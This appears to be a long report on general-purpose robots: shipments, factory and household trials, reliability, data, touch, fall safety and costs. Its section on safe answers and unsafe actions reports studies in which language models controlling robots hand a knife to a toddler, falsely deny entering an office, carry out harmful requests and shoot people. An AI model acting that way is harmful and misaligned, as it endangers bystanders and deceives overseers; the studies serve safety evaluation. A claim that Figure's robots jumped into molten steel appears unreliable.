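All the counts show rapid growth, and Chinese companies dominate. Counterpoint Research (2026) estimates that AgiBot shipped about 9,700 humanoids in the first half of 2026 and Unitree more than 7,000, which is about three-quarters of the total between them. It also breaks down shipments by use:

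| Use | Share, first half of 2026 | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Entertainment, research and data collection | 63% | 14,000 |
| Service and guidance | 19% | 4,200 |
| Manufacturing | 13% | 2,900 |
| Warehousing and logistics | 5% | 1,100 |

(The first share is what remains after the other three. Counterpoint says only that it is above 60%.)

In China, companies rent out AgiBot's small X2 humanoids for performances, while many of Unitree's G1 robots go to laboratories and schools. AgiBot also had about 100 teleoperated humanoids collecting data for up to 17 hours a day, according to Stanford HAI. The recordings help train other robots.

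TechNode (2026) reports that industrial and commercial uses made up more than 70% of shipments in the same six months, which seems to contradict Counterpoint's breakdown. Both counts could be right if "commercial" includes robots that companies rent out for shows, so the 70% figure is weak evidence that humanoids have moved into ordinary jobs.

The mix may be changing. Counterpoint counted more than 16,000 humanoid robot shipments in the third quarter, and 东方财富网's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026) reports that most of the growth came from robots that serve people in parks, shops and other public places. Pepper had that kind of job too, but some of the new robots do more than greet people. Galbot, for example, works with the delivery company Meituan on automated pharmacies. Shipment figures can't show how many of these robots work autonomously or how many customers will keep them.

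### Humanoids in factories and warehouses

Most of what is known about humanoids at work comes from the companies that make or use them:

| Robot and site | Job | Who supplied the figures | Stage of arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figure 02 at BMW, South Carolina | Loading parts | Figure | Pilot of paid work, now over |
| Agility's Digit at GXO, a logistics company | Moving plastic bins | Probably Agility | Paid work, one job |
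| Humanoids at CATL, a Chinese battery maker | Plugging connectors into battery packs | CATL | Pilot of paid work |
| AgiBot G2 at two Chinese manufacturers | Work on electronics and car-parts lines | Counterpoint, with no success rate | Early paid work |
| Tesla's Optimus at Tesla | Moving materials | Tesla | In-house trial |
| Apptronik's Apollo 2 at Mercedes-Benz | Sorting metal brackets | Google DeepMind and Apptronik | Demonstration on working lines |

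**Figure's deployment at BMW** is one of the best-documented cases. Over 11 months, the Figure 02 robot ran for more than 1,250 hours and loaded more than 90,000 parts, which went into over 30,000 vehicles. That is about one part every 50 seconds and roughly 26 hours of work a week. These totals show that a humanoid can keep doing one factory job for months, but they don't include how often it failed or needed help. *A new AI model for general-purpose humanoid robots* (Fox, 2026) describes how Figure has since scrapped most of its Figure 02 robots by having them jump into a furnace of molten steel.

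**Digit** has a stronger claim to paid work. New Market Pitch's *Humanoid Robotics Leaderboard Tracker (2026)* reports that Digit has moved more than 100,000 bins for GXO under a paid contract. New Market Pitch sells market research, and the number probably comes from Agility, Digit's maker. Like the BMW total, it was reported without a failure rate.

**Chinese factories** have the widest range of pilots. CATL claims that its humanoids insert connectors with 99% reliability at human speed. That would be impressive, because the connectors hang from flexible cables that twist and sag. Galbot announced in March 2026 that it had successfully tested a robot on CATL's production lines. UBTECH, which sells mainly to car and electronics manufacturers, delivered about 1,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026 and raised its 2026 shipment target for the Walker S series to 5,000. A robot delivered to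 a factory hasn't necessarily replaced a worker, and Counterpoint expected many of the pilots to become larger deployments only in the second half of the year.

**Tesla's Optimus** is harder to assess. Stanford HAI lists its use as internal logistics and says that Tesla plans to sell it to others by 2027. Omdia estimates that Tesla shipped a few hundred or fewer in 2025, but Robotics and Automation News (2026) reports that Counterpoint gives Tesla nearly 5% of that year's installations, which would be close to 800 robots. Since Tesla is its own customer, neither figure is evidence that an outside buyer would find Optimus worth paying for.

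### The Mercedes-Benz trial

In November 2026 Google DeepMind reported a 96% success rate for an Apollo 2 humanoid on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. The robot's job, called kitting, is to take metal brackets from a bin of loose parts in the order the line will need them and put each one in the right container.

Kitting is a sensible first job for a humanoid because the robot must pick parts out of a jumble, which is hard for a scripted arm, but does not have to fit them together. According to 宋 (2026), in *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型*, Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, said that a few weeks of extra training for the job had greatly improved performance, and that it dropped only slightly when the robot moved to the real lines.

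Google calls the trial a proof of concept. The Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网) notes that the company did not disclose how long the task took, how many attempts the robot made or how fast the line was running. The success rate is much less certain if the robot made few attempts. If it succeeded in 24 out of 25, its true success rate could plausibly be from about 80% to 99%. With 960 successes out of 1,000, the range would be about 95% to 97%.

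The trial was therefore at the first stage, demonstration, even though it took place in real factories. It would count as paid work only if the robot kept up with the line for whole shifts without an engineer watching.

### Chores and homes

Folding laundry is the household chore that robots are closest to doing for pay, but so far the customers are businesses. DYNA Robotics' machines folded more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, and 99% of the towels met the quality standard. Towels vary much less than a family's laundry does. Physical Intelligence reports 95% success on T-shirts and shorts, but 75% on harder items such as jeans.

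Humanoids for the home are only starting to go on sale. In April 2026, Stanford HAI reported that 1X had a waiting list for its household humanoid, NEO, and planned to deliver it in the United States that year. 1X has shown NEO watering plants, but Rivière and Denain think the robot was not acting autonomously.

In 2026, Figure tested its newer Figure 03 robot in 30 homes around San Francisco. The robot's tasks were tidying living rooms, making beds and folding towels, and it had no training data from those homes. It completed the whole task 56% of the time, compared with 8% for an otherwise identical system without Figure's new pre-training. Figure ran the test itself, but it gave no credit for half-finished tasks, which makes the result more informative than most.

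This is progress on the second stage, working in unfamiliar places. In February, Rivière and Denain had found no evidence that Figure's robots could tidy new places. But a robot that leaves the job unfinished almost half the time still needs someone at home to check on it.

### Holson's household challenge

Benjie Holson's challenge shows how quickly the first stage can pass. In September 2025 he published 15 tasks at bronze, silver and gold levels, from opening a door with a round knob to buttoning and hanging up a dress shirt. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, Holson says he expected robots to do some bronze tasks within a month or two and most silver and gold tasks over the following six months, though he thought the hardest might take a year to a year and a half.

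Physical Intelligence completed 11 of Holson's 15 tasks in about three months. Its robots washed windows, spread peanut butter and used a dog-waste bag. For most of the tasks, the company collected less than nine hours of task-specific recordings. Holson had believed home robots were at least 15 years away, and he now says they are at least six years away. He has since published a harder set of tasks.

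Holson's revised estimate is still cautious because the demonstrations didn't test much variation. He says a robot that can handle a sock on one table might fail with a different sock, table or lighting, and he thinks each step towards generality takes roughly ten times as much data. The robots also failed at these tasks about half the time, so quick progress through the list is a poor guide to when they will be reliable.

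### Household benchmarks

The simulated household contest in the *AI Index* used BEHAVIOR-1K, a benchmark of 1,000 activities that researchers built after asking people which chores they wanted help with. The best team fully completed only 12.4% of the contest's tasks. With partial credit, it met about 26% of the objectives.

Progress has been much faster on RLBench, which has shorter tasks. The best success rate on 18 of its tasks rose from about 48% in 2022 to 89.4%, with 100 training demonstrations per task. Task length alone could explain much of the gap between the two benchmarks, because a robot that succeeds at 89.4% of short tasks would complete 19 in a row only about 12% of the time. The benchmarks also differ in other ways, and both results are old enough that current models would probably do better.

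### How reliable is reliable enough?

The same arithmetic applies to the Mercedes-Benz result. If p is the chance that one step succeeds and each step is independent, then:

chance of finishing a chore with n steps = pⁿ

expected failures in N picks = N × (1 − p)

At 96% per step, a ten-step chore succeeds 0.96¹⁰ ≈ 66% of the time, and a shift with 500 picks has 500 × 0.04 = 20 failures. Other success rates give:

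| Success rate per step | Ten-step chore succeeds | Failures in 500 picks |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 50 |
| 96% | 66% | 20 |
| 99% | 90% | 5 |
| 99.9% | 99% | 0.5 |

A robot that fails twenty times in an eight-hour shift fails once every 24 minutes on average, so someone would have to stay nearby. At a 99.9% success rate, it would fail about once every two shifts, and one person could look after many robots.

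Retries make the robot more likely to finish the chore. Suppose it notices half of its failures and retries each of those once, again with a 96% chance of success. Its success rate per step rises to about 98%, and it completes the ten-step chore 81% of the time. But whatever caused the first failure, such as an oddly shaped bracket, may well cause the retry to fail too, which would make the improvement smaller.

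Rivière and Denain say warehouse picking requires more than 99% reliability. Roboticists they interviewed put existing systems above that, possibly at 99.9%. The failure rate an employer will accept also depends on how much disruption a failure causes. A worker can refold a towel in seconds, and Vulcan can call for help when it can't handle an item, but a missing bracket could hold up a car's assembly. One reader quoted by 智东西 said of the Mercedes-Benz trial that the remaining 4% is what matters on an assembly line.

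Households might accept more failures than warehouses do. Rivière and Denain consider 90% reliability enough to open a large consumer market, but that figure applies to a whole chore. A ten-step chore would need about 99% reliability per step to reach 90% overall, which is close to what warehouses already require. Figure's 56% would correspond to about 94% per step, so its robot would have to fail less than a fifth as often at each step to reach 90%.

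## What still limits robots in homes and open workplaces?

Robots have far less training data than language models, most have little or no sense of touch, and a full-sized humanoid can injure someone just by falling over. The data shortage looks less serious than it did in 2025, because companies are recording much more and general models need less of it. Cameras have also replaced touch in more tasks than many roboticists expected. Safety is the least solved of the three problems, particularly in homes, where robots can't be fenced off from people.

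### The 100,000-year data gap

Lack of data was one of OpenAI's reasons for leaving robotics in 2020. The best-known estimate of the shortage comes from Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at Berkeley and co-founder of the warehouse company Ambi Robotics. Goldberg (2025) calculates in *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics* that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view all the data used to train a large vision-language model. The largest teleoperated robot dataset he knew of contained about one year of data.

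The first figure is easy to check roughly. The biggest AI models learn from tens of trillions of tokens, according to Potter (2026), in *How to Train Your Robot*. Suppose a model learns from 15 trillion tokens, a token is three-quarters of a word, and someone reads 240 words a minute without ever stopping:

15 trillion × 0.75 = 11.25 trillion words

11.25 trillion ÷ 240 ≈ 47 billion minutes ≈ 89,000 years

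The robot figure also holds up. Physical Intelligence's 10,000 hours of recordings for π0, from 2024, come to about 1.1 years.

Text and photographs can't directly fill the gap in training data, because a robot policy learns from video paired with the motor commands that produced each movement, and the internet has almost no such pairs. Goldberg points out that collecting a "ChatGPT-sized" dataset at a rate of one year of data per year would take 100,000 years. He intends this as an argument for collecting data differently. He accepts that learning from data will eventually produce general-purpose robots, but doubts it will happen soon.

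His calculation assumes that people keep collecting data at the same rate and that a robot needs as much data as a chatbot. Both assumptions now look doubtful.

### Larger datasets

Generalist AI's data has grown fastest, partly because people can record it without a robot. They wear "data hands", which *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums* describes as pincers that capture small movements and images during manual work. The company's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* reports 270,000 hours of recordings from thousands of homes, warehouses and workplaces. Five months later, Generalist had more than 500,000 hours.

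| Data | Hours | Years, counted day and night |
|---|---|---|
| Physical Intelligence's recordings for π0, 2024 | 10,000 | 1.1 |
| Generalist's GEN-0, November 2025 | 270,000 | 31 |
| Generalist's GEN-1, April 2026 | over 500,000 | over 57 |
| All of YouTube, by Goldberg's estimate | 307 million | 35,000 |
| Text and images for a vision-language model, by Goldberg's estimate | 876 million | 100,000 |

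If Generalist kept adding 230,000 hours of data every five months, it would take about 1,600 years to reach 100,000 years of data. If its dataset instead kept growing by a factor of about 1.85 every five months, it would take about five years. Two data points are too few to show which is more realistic, but Goldberg's conclusion depends heavily on the assumption of a constant rate.

Money isn't an absolute barrier either. At an assumed wage of $20 an hour, 876 million hours would cost about $17.5 billion, or 1.6 times OpenAI's reported operating loss for one quarter of 2026. It would be harder to find sufficiently varied work for the equivalent of 438,000 people for a year, and variety matters because a million hours of towel folding would teach a robot very little about dishwashers.

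### How performance depends on data

Generalist has also measured what extra data achieves. It trained models on different amounts of general data, then trained each one further on a particular set of tasks, such as handling clothes. It then measured how far each model's predicted next movement was from the recorded one. The error fell predictably as the amount of general data grew. Relationships like this, called scaling laws, usually have the form:

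error = (c ÷ D)^a

D is the amount of data, and c and a are constants that researchers fit to the results. If a were 0.2, for example, doubling the data would cut the error by 13%, and halving the error would take 32 times as much data. A developer can use such a curve to estimate how much data a task will need before paying for the data.

Generalist AI's measurement of prediction error doesn't establish its conclusion that robotics "is no longer limited by data". Prediction error describes how closely a model matches a recording, and a robot can match the recording closely and still fail. An error of half a centimetre is harmless when a robot puts down a towel but serious when it puts a key in a lock. Generalist also sells robot models and chose the tasks itself.

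The company's later results are hard to explain by data alone. Between GEN-0 and GEN-1, its average failure rate on several simple tasks fell from 36% to 1%, although the amount of data less than doubled. Either a small reduction in error can sharply raise success rates, or other changes to the model and its training caused much of the improvement.

### Video, simulation and working robots

YouTube contains far more footage of people cooking and folding laundry than any company could record. But Goldberg argues that recovering exact finger movements in three dimensions from a flat image is extremely difficult, and he doesn't expect a solution in the foreseeable future. World action models partly avoid this problem because they learn how objects move from video and need robot recordings mainly to connect those movements to motors. Companies can also record better video. Tesla's workers wear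 helmets and backpacks with five cameras while doing ordinary tasks, according to a press report that Brooks quotes.

Simulation can produce unlimited data, and it already works well for walking, flying and backflips. Goldberg considers it unreliable for manipulation, which depends on tiny deformations and on friction that changes across a surface. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. Everyday Robots' waste-sorting results mostly support his view. Simulation gave the policy a useful start, but practice on physical robots clearly improved it.

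Goldberg proposes putting robots to work at narrow jobs and saving the data they record. Ambi's package-sorting machines collected 22 years of data in four years while sorting more than 100 million packages, or about one every seven seconds of robot time. The machines drop a package a few times an hour, and people then help. If "a few" means three, the failure rate is about 0.6%, which is low enough that customers pay for the machines. Ambi then used the data to help its machines stack packages, a different skill.

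Goldberg would make robots reliable enough to start work by combining learning with what he calls "good old-fashioned engineering", such as geometric calculations that engineers can test separately. His company benefits if this argument is right, but its working business also supports the argument. The argument is weakest on how robots would move on to very different jobs. Sorting and stacking both involve packages in a warehouse, and it isn't clear which sequence of profitable jobs would lead from there to cleaning a bathroom.

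### Models that need less robot data

A robot may not need 100,000 years of its own data if it starts with a model already trained on internet data. Benjie Holson, who set the household challenge for humanoids, told Scientific American he used to doubt that language models were much use in robotics, because listing the steps for making tea was easy and the hard part was picking up and filling the teapot. He now thinks pre-training helps with the hard part too, because a model that already has information about teapots and water doesn't have to learn basic geometry from demonstrations.

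The amount of robot data needed per task has fallen quickly. Generalist says GEN-1 needed only about an hour of robot data for each of its results, according to The Robot Report. Li reports that for GEN-1.5, the company cut the training updates needed to learn a new task from hundreds to dozens. The model can also adapt without any training updates. In the test where the robot swept up blocks with a banana, researchers also gave it a dustpan, and it pushed the blocks onto the dustpan with its other hand and tipped them into the bowl.

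HomeBody reduces the need for data the most, since Huh and colleagues needed no training data from the kitchen. But someone still had to create the robot's five skills, so the system reduces the need for data about new places more than about new movements. The data gap is therefore widest for movements that few people have recorded and that simulators model badly, many of which depend on touch.

### Brooks's argument about touch

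In his September 2025 essay, Rodney Brooks argues that companies are collecting the wrong data, so more of it won't help. Figure and Tesla planned to train humanoids largely on video of people using their hands. Brooks expects this to fail, for the following reasons:

1. Learning from huge datasets has worked for speech, images and text, but engineers first prepared the data in ways that suit human perception. Speech systems, for example, usually cut sound into frames of about 25 milliseconds and split it into frequency bands, using methods from telephone research into what a listener needs to hear.
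2. This preparation was possible because people had long been able to record sound, images and language and reproduce them elsewhere. Nobody has an equivalent technology for touch.
3. Human dexterity depends on touch. The hand has about 17,000 sensors for light pressure, roughly 1,000 of them at each fingertip, and muscles and tendons also sense force.
4. Video records none of this, so a robot can't learn dexterity from video alone.

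Brooks illustrates the third step with an experiment from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden. A woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anaesthetised, she fumbled repeatedly and took four times as long.

He also doubts that companies are training robots to learn the right thing. People seem to follow a plan, such as "find the edge, then lift", and use touch to adjust it as they go, whereas a robot policy usually chooses each movement from the latest sensor readings.

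Some teleoperation data has the same weakness. Brooks endorses Holson's list of teleoperation's problems: operators get no standard feedback about force at the wrist, can do little with the robot's fingers except open and close them, feel nothing through them, and are precise only to about 1 to 3 centimetres. A research group at MIT has tried to improve on this with a glove that holds a robot hand about 10 centimetres from the wearer's own. The wearer feels resistance at the joints, and touch sensors on the robot hand record each contact.

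### What cameras can replace

Brooks pointed to Holson's tasks as things any humanoid would have to do. Within months of Brooks's essay, Physical Intelligence's robots had done most of them without force sensors.

The robots managed this because force often has visible effects. Physical Intelligence puts a camera on the wrist, close to the fingers. When the gripper closes, its rubber pads bend and the object may deform. When the robot spreads peanut butter, the knife bends and the bread flattens. A model can learn from these images how hard the robot is pressing. Sunday Robotics, which also relies on wrist cameras, completed Holson's task of rolling up matched socks.

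This is strong evidence against the idea that robots need touch sensors for most household tasks, but weaker evidence against Brooks's narrower claim. Brooks was criticising plans to learn from video of people, while Physical Intelligence's robots learned from teleoperation, so their training data included the motor commands. The robots also used simple grippers rather than human-like hands, and on average succeeded only about half the time.

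Readers of the essay raised other objections. One mentioned Kim Stenger, who was born without a sense of touch but lives independently and has a job. Brooks replied that her dexterity is very different from what factory work or nursing requires, and that nobody without touch can find the right object in a bag they can't see into. Another reader noted that sceptics once thought language models would need experience of the world to master language. Brooks concedes in the essay that the success of language models surprised him, so he can't rule out a similar surprise with robot hands.

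The bag example illustrates the limits of relying on cameras alone fairly well. When Scientific American asked Holson how a robot would find keys in a pocket, he said nobody knew yet. Touch sensors are still more expensive, more delicate and far less developed than cameras.

Cameras can also mislead a robot about objects in plain view. *Embodied AI Fails the Mirror Test* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) added mirrors to the simulated RoboDojo tasks and tested five robot policies. Many performed worse, often because they mistook reflections for real objects. Homes have many reflective surfaces, such as mirrors, windows and oven doors. If a robot reached for a reflection, a fingertip sensor would quickly show that there was nothing to grasp.

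Some developers are now adding touch sensors. Figure, one of Brooks's two main examples of a company that relied on video, has put them in the fingertips of its newer robot. Touch will probably matter most for work inside cupboards and bags, for precise assembly, and for handling people, where a robot can't learn the right pressure by seeing the damage from pressing too hard.

### The danger of a falling robot

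A humanoid robot could be unsafe to stand next to even if its hands worked perfectly. Human legs are springy and store energy in their tendons from one step to the next. Brooks explains that current humanoids are stiff and stay upright by using powerful motors to correct each loss of balance. When a correction works, the legs push the extra energy from the motors into the ground within a few hundred milliseconds. But if the robot falls, its metal legs are still moving fast and may hit someone nearby.

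Small humanoids that seem harmless are a poor guide to large ones. If every length doubles, the volume and the mass increase by 2³ = 8. A leg swinging at the same speed then carries eight times as much energy. The fall itself gets worse still, because the robot's centre of mass also starts twice as high:

energy of a fall ≈ mass × 9.8 × height of the centre of mass

For a 70-kilogram robot with its centre of mass at 0.9 metres, this gives about 620 joules. An exact half-size copy would weigh 8.75 kilograms and have about 39 joules, one-sixteenth as much. Real robots don't scale exactly like this, but full-sized ones are clearly much more dangerous.

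Cutting the power is the usual way to make a machine safe in an emergency, but it makes a balancing robot fall over. Brooks, who once stood too close to a Digit humanoid when it fell, advises people to stay at least 3 metres from any full-sized walking robot, and few kitchens are large enough to allow that.

Wheels remove most of the danger from falling. Holson recommends a "centaur", with arms and a head on a wheeled base, as a much easier route to safety. Physical Intelligence's home robots already use wheeled bases, so falling mainly limits legged humanoids, not general-purpose robots as a whole. However, a wheeled robot can't climb stairs, and it can still crush a finger or spill boiling water.

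Holson thinks humanoid companies plan instead to make their robots so valuable that society accepts the risk, as it does with cars. That might work in a factory that trains its staff, but it seems less likely to work for a robot that helps frail people out of bed, which is one of the main jobs these companies have in mind.

### Safety standards for balancing robots

In autumn 2025, humanoids could work in industry if a barrier kept people away from them. A commenter on Brooks's essay, writing as a representative of Digit's maker, Agility, said that regulators already accept this arrangement for robots in general. The commenter said that industrial safety standards were still being expanded to cover humanoids, and gave 24 months as a conservative estimate for a Digit that could safely leave its enclosure.

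That would be autumn 2027, and only in industrial workplaces. But Brooks expects no certification for full-sized walking robots in areas shared with people until someone invents a much safer way for them to walk. He says approval is already very hard to get for wheeled robots. Both he and Agility have a commercial interest in when walking robots are certified.

Barriers work in a warehouse, where Digit can move bins on one side of a fence. But needing a barrier removes much of the reason to use a humanoid, which is to work in spaces built for people without changing them. In Europe, new machinery rules on AI-based safety functions will require makers to prove more.

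### Safe answers and unsafe actions

A robot's software can cause harm even if the robot never falls. In work for Anthropic published in December 2026, Bhamidipaty and colleagues tested the five latest generally available Claude models in six everyday situations. They first described each situation in text, then had the models control a simulated robot in it.

The models were nearly always helpful, honest and harmless in text, but often were not when controlling the robot. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. In 62 of 100, Claude Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office, although it knew or suspected that it had.

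Because the models often misread their surroundings, better perception should prevent some of these failures. It wouldn't fix the false denials, since Fable 5.1 at least suspected the truth. Bhamidipaty and colleagues warn that they designed the experiments to bring out failures, so figures such as the 30% rate for handing a child a knife don't show how often household robots would do this. The experiments do show that a model's good answers in text are poor evidence of how it will behave when controlling a robot.

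*Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026) supports this conclusion with physical trials. The researchers gave models harmful requests involving objects such as a burner, a toaster and a brick, and recorded how often the models refused:

| How the model received the request | Refusals |
|---|---|
| As a user's question in text | 73% |
| As a robot's task, in text only | 84% |
| Writing a program for a simulated robot | 25% |
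| Setting hand targets for a simulated robot | 19% |
| Setting joint positions for a simulated robot | 19% |

Six of the models refused 18% of 612 trials on a physical robot, compared with 72% of the same kind of request in text. GPT-5.6 Sol refused every text request, but neither it nor GPT-6 Sol refused any of their 201 physical trials.

Poor perception can't explain all of this. When the models received the same list of objects in both conditions, they refused the brick task in 68 of 70 text samples but never while controlling the robot. They evidently had the information they needed, but their safety training didn't carry over to robot control.

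There are signs that developers can fix this. *We Gave Five AIs a Robot, a Package and a Gun* (Kezin, hronir and Chua, 2026) put models in charge of a simulated delivery robot that had a gun among its tools. GPT-5.6 shot a protester who was blocking a warehouse entrance in 21 of 30 runs, and Gemini 4 Neon shot a man who was beating a worker in 20 of 30. But Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra never shot anyone. This difference suggests that giving a language model a body doesn't inevitably lead to this behaviour, although two scenes are too few to show that a model is safe.

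Rare mistakes would still add up, as they do on a production line. In *What "Safe Robot" Means*, Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026) calculate that a robot making 10,000 movements a day with 99% reliability would make 100 mistakes a day. Most would be harmless, such as dropping a sock. Limits on speed and force would make many of the others less dangerous, but they wouldn't stop a robot from slowly and gently handing a knife to a toddler. To prevent that, the robot would need a reliable check on what it is holding and who is in front of it, and the models in Bhamidipaty and colleagues' simulations often got both wrong.

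## When does a robot cost less than a worker?

At present, a robot is cheaper than a worker only if it works long hours, does the job nearly as fast as a person and needs very little supervision. Few jobs meet all of these conditions. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that robots could do about a third of American work, measured in hours, but only 0.3% of it more cheaply than people. Prices for humanoids are falling quickly, but the robot is only part of the cost. The comparison is different for households, because most would be saving their own time rather than a wage.

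### Anthropic's estimate

Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) covers every kind of machine that senses and acts by itself, so most of the robots in it are not general-purpose. The study compared them with workers as follows:

1. Anthropic took about 19,000 tasks from about 900 American occupations and had Claude estimate how much working time each one takes up.
2. Claude rated whether present robots could do each task, and in what kind of place: one designed for robots, such as an assembly line; an orderly one shared with people, such as a warehouse; or an unpredictable one, such as a street.
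3. Claude estimated the yearly cost of having robots do as much of the task as one person does. This included buying and installing them, maintenance, power and human supervision.
4. Anthropic compared that cost with the worker's wage.

The main results, including details from 최 (2026), in *로봇, 육체 업무 74% 수행 가능⋯사람보다 싼 일은 0.3%에 그쳐*, were:

| Kind of work | Share of US working time |
|---|---|
| Physical tasks | 46% |
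| Physical tasks that robots can do in at least one kind of place | 34% |
| Tasks that robots can do more cheaply than people | 0.3% |
| The same, if robots were 20% cheaper | 0.8% |
| The same, after about 40 years of price falls at the past rate | 10% |

Robots cost less than workers for under 1% of the work they can do. Packing is one of the few occupations where they can compete on cost, and they can do 97% of its tasks. Most other jobs are harder to automate at a competitive cost. For example, a robot with cameras can weld, but a welder also lines up heavy parts, climbs ladders and inspects the finished joint. Automating all of these tasks would cost about five times as much as the worker. A general-purpose robot could lower that cost more than a cheaper welding arm would, since one machine might do the other tasks too.

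These figures are rough estimates, not measurements from workplaces, and Claude sometimes inferred what robots can do from similar tasks (中村, 2026, *ロボットは、人より安く働けるか*). An error in the cost estimates would matter most for the 0.3% figure, which more than doubles with a 20% change in price.

### What the 40 years depend on

According to 최, the 40-year figure assumes that robot prices fall by about 3% a year. After 40 years, a robot would cost 0.97⁴⁰ ≈ 30% of its present price, a fall of about 70%. The same fall takes much less time at other rates:

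| Yearly fall in price | Years until robots are 70% cheaper |
|---|---|
| 3% | 40 |
| 5% | 24 |
| 10% | 12 |
| 20% | 5 to 6 |

The calculation also suggests that most robots are far from competing with workers on cost. If the whole cost of a robot fell as fast as its price, robots that now cost up to 3.4 times as much as a worker would break even within 40 years. They would cover 10% of working time. Robots could do another 24%, but would still be too expensive by then. Welding robots, which now cost five times as much as a worker, would take about 53 years to break even.

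Wages also matter, and Anthropic held them fixed. Agility Robotics, the maker of the Digit humanoid, assumes in its cost model that wages will rise 5% a year. If robots became 3% cheaper each year while wages grew that fast, the cost of a robot relative to a worker would fall 70% in about 15 years. That is probably too optimistic, because 5% is high for a long period and some of it would be inflation, which raises the cost of robots too. Robots can also hold down the wages of the workers they compete with. Anthropic finds that over the past 50 years, wages and employment declined more in jobs more exposed to robots.

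### Are prices falling faster now?

Humanoid prices have recently fallen much faster than 3% a year. RethinkX's *How much will robots cost in the future?* (2026) reports that one leading manufacturer's average price was about $85,000 in 2023, and that by June 2026 the cheapest full-size humanoids sold for well under $20,000. A fall from $85,000 to $20,000 in three years would be about 38% a year. But this calculation compares one company's average with the cheapest models from any company, and an average can also fall because a maker starts selling smaller, simpler robots. RethinkX, a think tank that expects robots to transform the economy, also says that high-end industrial humanoids still cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

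Older industrial robots became cheaper at very different rates depending on their job. The economist Adachi found that the average cost of Japanese robots fell by between 0 and 150% from 1992 to 2007, depending on the occupation. A price can't fall by more than 100%, so these are presumably logarithmic changes, and the largest would mean a fall of about 78%, or nearly 10% a year. Lithium-ion battery packs became cheaper faster than that. Their price fell by nearly 90% in the 2010s, or about 20% a year.

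Batteries became cheaper largely because factories made so many more of them. For many manufactured goods, the price falls by a roughly constant percentage each time the total number ever made doubles. If that percentage is 20%, which is close to the figure for batteries and solar panels, then:

price after n doublings = present price × 0.8ⁿ

A 70% fall takes about 5.4 doublings, or 42 times as many units. Makers have shipped a little over 50,000 humanoids since the start of 2025, so their total would have to reach about 2 million. The early doublings could come quickly, since shipments are growing fast from a small base. Industrial arms are a mature product, so each doubling takes much longer, which may be why their prices fall slowly.

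Humanoid prices will therefore probably fall faster than 3% a year, at least for the next several years. But nobody has yet shown that the cheapest humanoids can do the work of the expensive ones. Laboratories and schools buy many of the small ones, and they don't need a machine that can lift boxes for 20 hours a day.

### The hourly cost of one humanoid

Published estimates of what a humanoid costs per hour vary widely. *Does a robot cost $2 or $35 an hour?* (Minevich, 2026), written with the venture investor Navin Chaddha, lists $2 from the consultancy Roland Berger, $10 to $12 from JPMorgan and more than $35 from early industrial deployments. The $2 covers energy, software, a network connection and scheduled maintenance, but not the cost of the robot itself.

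Agility had to file its cost model before its stock-market listing in November 2026, which allows a more complete estimate. *一台人形机器人，到底要工作多久才能回本？* (越十三, 2026) reports that Agility's next Digit robot costs about $200,000, plus $20,000 for deployment and $36,000 a year for software and maintenance, or about $400,000 over five years. Agility compares this with a worker who costs $30.50 an hour, including benefits.

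A fair comparison also has to include supervision and how much the robot gets done:

cost of the robot per hour = (price + deployment + yearly upkeep × years) ÷ (hours per year × years)

cost per worker-hour of output = (cost of the robot per hour + supervision per hour) ÷ (speed relative to a worker × success rate)

Suppose Digit works two shifts, or 4,000 hours a year, and one person at $30.50 an hour looks after ten robots. JPMorgan estimates that two humanoids do about as much as one worker, so the speed is 0.5. The success rate is 98%, about what Digit achieved moving bins for GXO. The robot then costs $20 an hour and supervision costs $3.05:

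(20 + 3.05) ÷ (0.5 × 0.98) ≈ $47

That is about one and a half times the cost of the worker. Changing one assumption at a time gives:

| Change | Cost per worker-hour of output |
|---|---|
| None | $47 |
| As fast as a worker | $24 |
| A fifth as fast as a worker | $118 |
| One supervisor for every robot | $103 |
| One shift (2,000 hours a year) | $88 |
| 120 hours a week | $32 |
| Lasts ten years | $36 |
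| Costs $20,000 instead of $200,000 | $29 |
| 90% success rate | $51 |

Speed matters most. Doubling it saves more than cutting the robot's price by 90%, because a slow robot takes more of its own time and its supervisor's for each task. Minevich puts more weight on hours of use, which also matter more than the price in this example. But there are only 8,760 hours in a year, so a robot that already works two shifts has limited room to add more. The formula understates the importance of the success rate because it counts a failure only as a lost attempt. In practice, a robot that often fails needs more supervision, which is one of the largest terms in the formula.

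Agility's most favourable claim, that a customer could recover the initial investment in 1.1 years, leaves out several of these costs. It assumes that Digit works 120 hours a week and replaces a worker throughout. As 越十三 explains, the calculation compares about $190,000 a year in wages with the $200,000 robot and doesn't fully include deployment or upkeep. Including both raises the payback period to 1.4 years. If Digit is half as fast as a worker, payback takes 3.7 years, even if the robot needs no supervision.

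Most of the first customers will rent their robots. *A warehouse robot's sticker price promises $2 an hour of labor* (Rojas, 2026) reports that renting a Digit robot costs about $102,000 a year, plus $25,000 for set-up. That comes to about $17 an hour if the robot works two 10-hour shifts a day, six days a week, but $51 an hour if it works 40 hours a week. If it gets as much done per hour as a worker, it becomes cheaper than the worker at about 68 hours a week.

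Agility has not published how many bins Digit moves in an hour. 钛媒体's *人形机器人的第一份公账，Agility Robotics上市前夜的深度解析* (2026) tries to estimate the rate from the 100,000 bins that Digit moved at GXO's site in Georgia. Over about 17 months, that is 196 a day, which a person could move in one shift. If Digit were a fifth as fast as a worker, the same output would cost 2.3 times as much as human labour, and at a fifteenth of the speed it would cost 6.9 times as much. These speeds are guesses, because nobody outside the companies can tell how many hours the robots worked each day, and the robots may often have stood idle. But they show that a low hourly rate is not enough to tell whether a robot costs less than a worker without a figure for its output.

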